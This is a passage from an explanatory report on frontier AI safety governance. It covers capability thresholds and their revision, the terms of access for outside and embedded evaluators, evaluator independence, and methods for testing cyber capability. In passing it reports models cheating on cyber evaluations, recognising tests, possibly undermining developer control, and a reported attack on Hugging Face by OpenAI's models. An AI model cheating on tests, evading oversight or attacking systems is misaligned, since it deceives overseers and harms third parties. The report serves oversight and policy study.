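Outsiders can easily check a numerical threshold, and a company under pressure would find it hard to reinterpret. Anthropic's 2023 policy was close to this approach. It relied on evaluations specified in advance and called for a sixfold safety margin in scale, so that testing would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 the company dropped both requirements. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks, that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin.

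The old rules had also been difficult to follow. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public record of revisions that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts by the model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Experts can consider evidence that fixed tests were not designed to capture, but their judgement gives outsiders less to check. This problem grows as models improve. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so the company relied more on noisy trends and on reports from its own staff. In an outside review of the public evidence on a later model, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR likewise pointed to the company's dependence on evaluations that need many hours of human work. A reasonable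 compromise is to let a fixed score trigger a full review by experts, who must explain their conclusion.

### "Cannot rule out" or "has been shown"

Developers must also decide how much evidence they need before they act. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary, so a rule that required proof would not yet have called for any action.

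The choice also affects how thoroughly a developer tests. A developer that must act whenever it cannot rule out a danger has a reason to test well, because poor testing leaves it with more safeguards to build. If it has to act only on proof, it can postpone that expense by testing poorly. The argument for requiring proof is that false alarms also do harm, such as when classifiers block legitimate biologists.

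A "cannot rule out" rule becomes less informative as models improve, because eventually every strong model triggers it. Anthropic has reached this point with its threshold for known weapons. It wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, that it was difficult to be fully confident whether the model passed the threshold. It treated the model as having passed because it had treated weaker models the same way. Once the safeguards are in place, the exact answer matters less, and Anthropic puts less effort into finding it.

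### A published or a secret threshold

Developers publish the wording of their thresholds, while the US government keeps its test for covered frontier models classified. Publication lets outsiders see whether a company kept its commitments and lets smaller developers copy the thresholds. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to score just below the threshold and avoids telling attackers which abilities testers consider decisive. However, the public cannot tell whether officials have changed a secret threshold, and companies cannot build safeguards for it without seeing it.

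Developers can keep most of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing the threshold and keeping the test questions private. They can also keep some of the supporting evidence private. Anthropic, for example, may remove sensitive material from its public risk reports, but must disclose the removal and share the full text with at least 200 employees.

### From wording to test scores

Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview are an example of how a developer applies a written policy to reach a decision. Anthropic tested the model against its thresholds for known and novel weapons, and for each test it stated which result it would treat as a sign of notable ability. The main biological results are below.

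| Threshold | Evidence | Notable result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | Median of 2 |
| Known weapons | Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Known weapons | Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Known weapons | Biologists write a laboratory protocol with the model's help | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18, on average | 4.3 |
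| Novel weapons | Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | At least a third give a 4 | None did |
| Novel weapons | Biologists plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help | One plan that is credible and owes much to the model | None |
| Novel weapons | Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | Above three-quarters of human specialists, then above the best | Passed the first mark, missed the second |

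The model reached three of the four marks listed for known weapons. The policy has no rule for whether three is enough, and Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident either way, but it applied the safeguards anyway. The fourth test may deserve the most weight because it covers a whole procedure. It has 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Participants averaged 4.3 of these failures, which is far from success but fewer than the 6.6 averaged by participants who used the previous model.

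Anthropic was more confident about novel weapons and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. It had already used judgement in choosing the pass marks. More than a dozen experts took part, so at least five would have had to give the highest grade for the model to cross the threshold. Anthropic defined that grade as help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. If it had accepted a grade of 3, two biology experts would have counted towards the total. The experts also worked with an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic judged comparable to the later one based on automated scores.

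Readers of a system card see the thresholds and the results at the same time, so they cannot always tell whether the thresholds were set before testing. Anthropic had described the long virology tasks and the image questions in earlier cards, which makes the thresholds for those tests easier to trust. Someone commissioning a test can avoid this doubt by giving the thresholds to an outside party before the model arrives.

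### Revising a threshold as models approach it

The April card also disclosed a problem with the wording of the threshold for novel weapons, which covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, it already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such people more productive in general. The company had meant a much larger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text.

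Version 3.3, dated 26 May, changed the threshold. A model now meets it only if it can replace the scarce expertise needed to make a new weapon, and if the team using it can complete every step from design to deployment. This is harder to satisfy than the old requirement, but the new threshold also covers less severe harm. It includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old one required damage far beyond that.

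The revision soon mattered for the June card for Claude Mythos 5, in which Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. Anthropic also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the old wording, that finding would have been hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold. The July verdict on Opus 5 rested partly on evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model, so the uncertainty about Mythos 5 carried over to Opus 5. In September, Anthropic again placed its newest model, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold "with some uncertainty".

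Critics think Anthropic is moving the threshold as its models approach it. thezvi objects that the new wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help. Anthropic says the revised text better matches the threat it is worried about. In its favour, Anthropic disclosed the problem before changing the wording, and it publishes each version with the changes marked. But it also wrote the rule, built the model and judged the result. It could answer much of the criticism by reporting results under both the old and the new wording for a year after each change.

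Developers can also change the safeguards attached to a threshold. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its stricter security standard had to stop, about a week before it first activated that standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that misuse by many people was more likely to come through a jailbreak.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The third version separates what the company will do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that the original policy had committed the company to pausing if safeguards were not ready.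 Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. In return it added regular risk reports and public safety goals, which give outsiders more information but are less binding than the earlier commitments.

OpenAI's 2025 revision reduced four levels (low, medium, high and critical) to two. OpenAI said each remaining level corresponds to a specific commitment. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI was now ready to release "high risk" models that have safeguards, whereas it had earlier promised to release nothing above medium risk. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, makes the more serious complaint that OpenAI had not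 yet worked out how it would respond to Critical ability. That question became urgent sixteen months later because of Astra.

Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026 but left both weapons thresholds unchanged. It rewrote the threshold for automated AI research, limited who must receive unredacted risk reports, and allowed several outside reviewers to divide a report among themselves. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording of those rules may change.

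### Clauses about competitors

Both companies also reserve the right to consider what their rivals do. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if another laboratory had already released a similar one. OpenAI describes the clause more narrowly, saying it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

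Anthropic's clauses mostly commit it to do more. If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. However, the policy defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger either commitment. A third clause applies regardless of that threshold. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a release.

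These clauses depend on knowing what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, but companies seldom know this about each other. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to use its best judgement. A mistake would matter more under OpenAI's clause, because that clause permits weaker requirements. If one company overestimated a rival's model and released its own under relaxed rules, a third company could cite that release to justify doing the same.

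## The terms on which evaluators get access to unreleased models

In the United States and Britain, outside evaluators such as CAISI, AISI and private organisations need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, while the EU AI Office can demand access by law. Evaluators and developers negotiate access agreements that set what the evaluator receives, for how long, and what it may say afterwards. If the agreement allows too little access or time, a dangerous model can look safe in testing. If it restricts what the evaluator may say, sound findings can be kept from the people who need them.

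### What an access agreement settles

| Term | Weak version | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Only an early version | Confidence that the results apply to the released model |
| Safeguards | Left on | Any way to tell refusal from inability |
| Time | A few days | The chance to repair faulty tasks and improve elicitation |
| Computing budget | Enough for one short attempt per task | Abilities that show only in long or repeated attempts |
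| Records | The model's final answers only | The reasons for its failures, and signs that it recognised the test |
| Who sees the results | Only the developer's own testers | Influence over the people who decide on release |
| Publication | Only with the developer's permission | The ability to warn anyone else |
| Redaction | Any information that is not already public | The evidence readers need to check the conclusion |

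Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. A test of an early checkpoint may miss abilities that later training adds, while a test of the final version may come too late to change anything. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Testers who have both can debug their tasks on the early version and repeat the important ones on the version customers will use.

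Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The difference between reduced and removed can be large. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, reports that AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this summer. A model without classifiers may still refuse requests because of its training, so testers need to record which safeguards remained.

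Evaluators need time because elicitation, or getting a model to show its full capabilities, is slow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 than it had with o1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's warning that more elicitation would probably have produced higher scores. Readers who saw the scores without that warning would probably have underestimated the models.

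A tester with a small computing budget can miss a dangerous capability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, a tester who can afford only one attempt has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. The chance rises to about 65% with ten attempts and about 96% with thirty. An attacker using a stolen credit card may be able to afford more attempts than the tester.

Evaluators often write one report for the developer and another for the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR sent each developer a private report, and the developers approved which of their non-public information could appear in the public one.

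A developer with a veto can stop publication entirely, while one with a right of redaction can only remove passages. Redaction can still badly weaken a report if it removes the main evidence. An evaluator who accepts redaction should at least keep the right to say that the developer removed material and whether the report's conclusions depend on it.

Few evaluators get good terms on everything. For cyber and biological testing, the first terms to insist on are probably access to the version intended for release and a reduction in its safeguards, because extra time and computing power cannot make up for testing the wrong model.

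### The American agreements

In May 2026, CAISI added partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said at the time that it had renegotiated the US institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and carry out related research. They also allow information to be shared with developers, who may then choose to improve their products. NIST said it had made the agreements flexible so that testing could keep up with advances in AI.

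NIST did not say in its announcement which terms it had renegotiated, and it gave no minimum testing period, computing budget or rule on who may publish. Flexible terms let CAISI respond quickly to an unusual model, but they make it hard for an outsider to know what any one of its 40 evaluations involved. A week of testing the final model with its safeguards off provides much stronger evidence than a day with an early version, but each would count as one evaluation.

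### Britain's access and the dispute over who tests first

AISI has no legal right to see a model either, and a developer that skips a test breaks no law. Leading developers have voluntarily let AISI test their models before release. AISI can offer them skilled testers and a government's attention.

In early September 2026, Anthropic released a model without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which it had not done before. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported the omission. The model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is designed for cybersecurity and life sciences and went to a restricted group of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra, the other leading American model, which came out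 the same week.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered the models released on 22 September.

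A senior American official told Politico that the purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic appeared to have complied, but neither company commented. The sources do not establish whether the request came before the release of Mythos 5.1 or was why Anthropic withheld it.

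There is a reasonable case for a short American head start, because a model that finds serious software flaws becomes more dangerous as more people get access to it, and the US government can warn American companies about those flaws fastest. But the order matters much less than whether the developer waits for both tests. If it releases the model as soon as the American review ends, AISI can only test a product already on sale, too late for its findings to change the safeguards at launch. The US government would also lose out, because British testers sometimes get different results, as they did with o1.

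The request seems to have lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relayed the report without confirmation from the White House or either company.

Anthropic and OpenAI released models in November, and it remains unclear whether AISI tested them first. The reported reversal would have allowed the companies to share the models before release, but did not require them to.

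### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators have traditionally received a nearly finished model and tested it from outside. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having a team of embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. One reason for the companies to act was that they had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

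In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a British evaluator that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues for embedding evaluators. A company's own staff may use a model long before the public does, so a dangerous model can cause harm before final testing begins. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot see by testing the model alone. Apollo cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happened well before the stage at which outsiders usually test.

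#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun work in its offices. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give METR employee-like access, and it encouraged its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues. METR has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

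Three weeks later, METR published its first major results, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. It learned far more this way than an outside tester could from a model's answers.

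METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

The right to redact that report was also broader than the one Anthropic announced in October, because it covered any non-public information. METR had started the work two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The next few reports will show whether the narrower categories matter much in practice. An embedded evaluator of biological risk would find it harder to publish its evidence, since the most informative evidence might also be the most dangerous to print.

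METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted Anthropic's view that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. METR had read a private version of the risk report, so it could challenge the company's judgement using much of the same evidence.

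#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common procedures for secure workspaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and delays before publication. The subjects and terms of the assessments differ between assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
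|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a possible later test of its monitors | Its own findings, after redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only, after redaction |
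| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed account of its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies the equipment and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or declined. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has kept internal, but it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes to that committee.

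The restriction on internal models is serious because the main argument for embedding is that dangerous behaviour can appear before release. Transluce could find such behaviour in an unreleased model and be unable to tell the public. The committee would know, so the finding could still affect OpenAI's decisions if the committee were willing to act.

Apollo Research has a larger pilot, with six staff working inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo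 can say so.

Several researchers think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

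The critics are right about the pledge, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but also welcomes the programme, because OpenAI chose credible partners and gave them access voluntarily. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose work looks to him like ordinary contracting.

#### Little coverage of cyber or biology

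The four OpenAI assessments cover alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend, and the safeguards around models during training and internal use. None of them measures how well a model can carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. METR's first reports from inside Anthropic were about automated research. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biology, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited publishing rights than it gives METR.

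Outside testers of cyber and biological capability therefore still work mostly under the older kind of agreement. For example, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5's offensive cybersecurity capability and of whether it could produce feasible plans for laboratory work. The tests were useful, but the testers saw less of the company than an embedded team would.

An embedded evaluator could read the logs, see how much effort went into elicitation and ask the staff which results worried them, which would help to show whether a low score came from a rushed test. Extending the existing programmes to cyber would be fairly simple, because developers already run cyber tests on their own computers. Biology would require evaluators with scarce expertise and tighter control of the material, but METR's experience suggests that a developer can share sensitive evidence with a small team and keep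 it out of the public report.

### How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot check Anthropic because it has too few staff, it is too close to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. But an examiner's power comes mainly from the fact that the bank cannot tell the examiner to leave, which the comparison leaves out.

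The September dispute shows that this worry also applies to governments. AISI reportedly lost its early access after a request from the White House, which was not a party to its arrangements with the developers. No evidence suggests that AISI had softened its findings to keep that access. But an institute that has lost access once has more reason to be cautious about reporting unwelcome findings.

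Payment is the most familiar conflict of interest, and developers have handled it in different ways. Neither METR nor Transluce is taking payment for its embedded work, although the developers cover computing costs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies, including the UK institute. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand losing any one developer's cooperation.

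Accenture, by contrast, is paid by the company it evaluates. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). If every developer paid into a common fund and none could choose its own evaluator, most of the financial pressure would be gone, but this would not help an evaluator whose reputation depends on getting access to models.

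Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such connections. Staff also move between institutes, nonprofits and developers, so an evaluator may be judging a former colleague or a future employer. OpenAI's procedures for embedded assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. These measures are sensible, but long exclusions would shrink the already small pool of people who can do the work, especially in biology.

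The case for relying on cooperation is that it gives evaluators information they would not know to demand. A law can require a company to hand over a model and a set of documents, but it is less likely to get an engineer to mention that a test was badly designed or spend an afternoon fixing the evaluator's tools. Von Arx, although critical of OpenAI's terms, says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. METR, for example, conducted fifteen interviews at Anthropic with the company's cooperation.

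This is a good argument for keeping cooperation, but a weaker one against legal powers. Bank examiners have legal powers and still talk to bank staff every day. A company that knows it must admit evaluators may also have more reason to build a working relationship with them. The evidence so far shows that voluntary access can be deep when a developer wants it to be, but can also disappear for the model that matters most. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which was Anthropic's most powerful model at the time.

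A legal right to a basic test, with voluntary agreements for anything deeper, would probably work better than either approach alone. Until such a right exists, developers and evaluators could copy Transluce's promise to publish what it asked for and what the company refused. This would take little effort, and readers would learn when a clean result came from a test that the developer had limited. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

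## Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks

Cyber evaluators use tasks that range from short puzzles to attacks on software that millions of people run. Puzzles are quicker to run and easier to repeat and mark, but realistic tests give better evidence of what an attacker could do with a model. The main methods are below, from narrow to realistic.

| Method | What the model must do | What success shows | What it leaves open |
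|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system | One or two hacking skills | Whether the model can combine many skills |
| Exploit development | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | Skill at the hardest part of many attacks | Whether the model could have found the flaw |
| Cyber ranges | Attack a simulated network in many steps | Planning and persistence | Whether defenders would have stopped the attack |
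| Search for unknown flaws | Break into current software in which nobody has planted a flaw | Ability against real products | How often it would succeed against other products |

### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI has 96 narrow cyber tasks, which cover skills such as web hacking, cryptography and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). It uses a fixed subset of 70 to compare new models with old ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number of tasks at each level of difficulty.

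| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025. The small number of expert tasks limits the precision of such scores. In the 70-task subset, learning to solve one more expert task would raise a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

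Capture-the-flag tasks are quick to mark, and the results leave little room for dispute apart from cheating, which AISI has found in all its cyber evaluations. But the model starts with the information that someone has planted a flaw, and it usually needs only a few skills to reach it. AISI began building simulated networks partly for this reason. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and did not represent the monitoring that real attackers face.

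Many of these tasks are also now too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that it had retired its internal capture-the-flag set because scores were close to the maximum. When a model solves nearly every task, its score shows only a minimum level of ability.

### Time horizons

AISI also uses its narrow tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The model's own working time may be quite different. Testers fit a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate, such as 80%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed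 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite.

If the horizon H doubles every d months, then after t months it will be:

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

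Independent estimates are close to the faster rate. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier analysis of five cyber benchmarks that found a doubling time of about five months, and METR's data on software engineering imply 4.2 months. The estimated task lengths agree less well. Peters estimated that the best models of June 2025 could complete only six-minute tasks, even at a 50% success rate. AISI's estimate was 16 minutes at the stricter 80% rate, for a model released a few months later. Peters gave each model a single attempt and used different tasks, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the task lengths.

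AISI could no longer properly measure the horizons of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, because they failed too rarely to show the task length at which their success rate would fall to 80%. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. Both models substantially exceeded the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not say by how much.

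The trend before April looks fairly solid, because AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out. The task lengths are less certain, because human experts had completed only a little over a third of the tasks under timed conditions and AISI relied on expert guesses for the rest.

AISI did not know whether the April jump was the start of a faster trend. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that its models then improved at roughly the old pace. It based this conclusion on an index of general ability, so the conclusion may not hold for cyber skill.

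The doubling time is most useful to someone commissioning a test for estimating how soon the test will become too easy. At 4.7 months per doubling, tasks need to be about six times as long as the best model can manage now to remain difficult in a year. The doubling time is less useful for judging danger, since a long task in the suite may have little in common with an attack on a real company.

### Exploit development

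An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner has not allowed. To test exploit development, evaluators normally tell the model about a known flaw and ask for a working exploit. This skill is dangerous even if the model cannot find flaws itself, because many systems stay unrepaired for some time after a flaw becomes public.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticise earlier benchmarks for treating a crash as success, because crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. They chose 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome, and defined 16 capabilities grouped into five stages, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. For each flaw, a model received a description and the published repair, then had three runs of up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one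 use of a tool. The model earned credit for a stage if any run reached it.

| Flaws on which the model succeeded, out of 41 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the engine's protective barrier | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gained abilities beyond that barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
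| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 at triggering the flaw and by 18 to 0 at running code. A benchmark that stopped at triggering the flaw would have shown only the smaller gap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes some of the spring's confusion about the two models to the same problem. Both had scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits.

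Lee and Brumley also varied the software around the model. With OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code by exploiting one flaw. Prompts that encouraged the models during a run raised GPT-5.5's count at the third stage from 13 to 22 but cut Gemini's from 16 to 8. None of these changes brought a public model near Mythos Preview, but their effects were large enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. The benchmark limits turns rather than money or time because prices and response speeds differ between providers for reasons unrelated to hacking ability.

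Public benchmark scores can also be inflated because a model may have learned about old flaws, and even the published exploits for them, during training. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but suspected that the score was inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different old flaw and exploited that one instead.

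OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

noze treats the drop from 100% to 39% as a measure of how far the old benchmark had worn out. Some of the drop may come from scoring. The 100% figure includes credit for partial progress and pools five attempts, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running code. The new score cannot be a simple count of flaws beaten, since 39% of 20 is 7.8. Comparing the two models on the recent flaws avoids this difficulty, and there Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol.

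Another benchmark, ExploitGym, covers more kinds of software. Its 869 challenges come from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system, and it gives no credit for partial progress. Astra solved 42.4% of them, while Sol solved 30.3% and Claude Opus 5 solved 22.0%. noze warns that the Chinese developer Z.ai reports its ExploitGym results as the number of tasks solved within a time limit, so readers cannot compare them with OpenAI's percentages.

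Anthropic's tests suggest that evaluators should measure finding flaws and exploiting them separately. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. *It was in the system card*, by onyxdigital, relays the figures from one test, which gave each model 250 trials at turning crashes in the Firefox browser into full exploits. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 trials, Opus 5 in 131 and Mythos 5 in 221.

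### Cyber ranges and "The Last Ones"

Most serious attacks involve more than one flaw. An intruder has to explore a network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must combine these steps.

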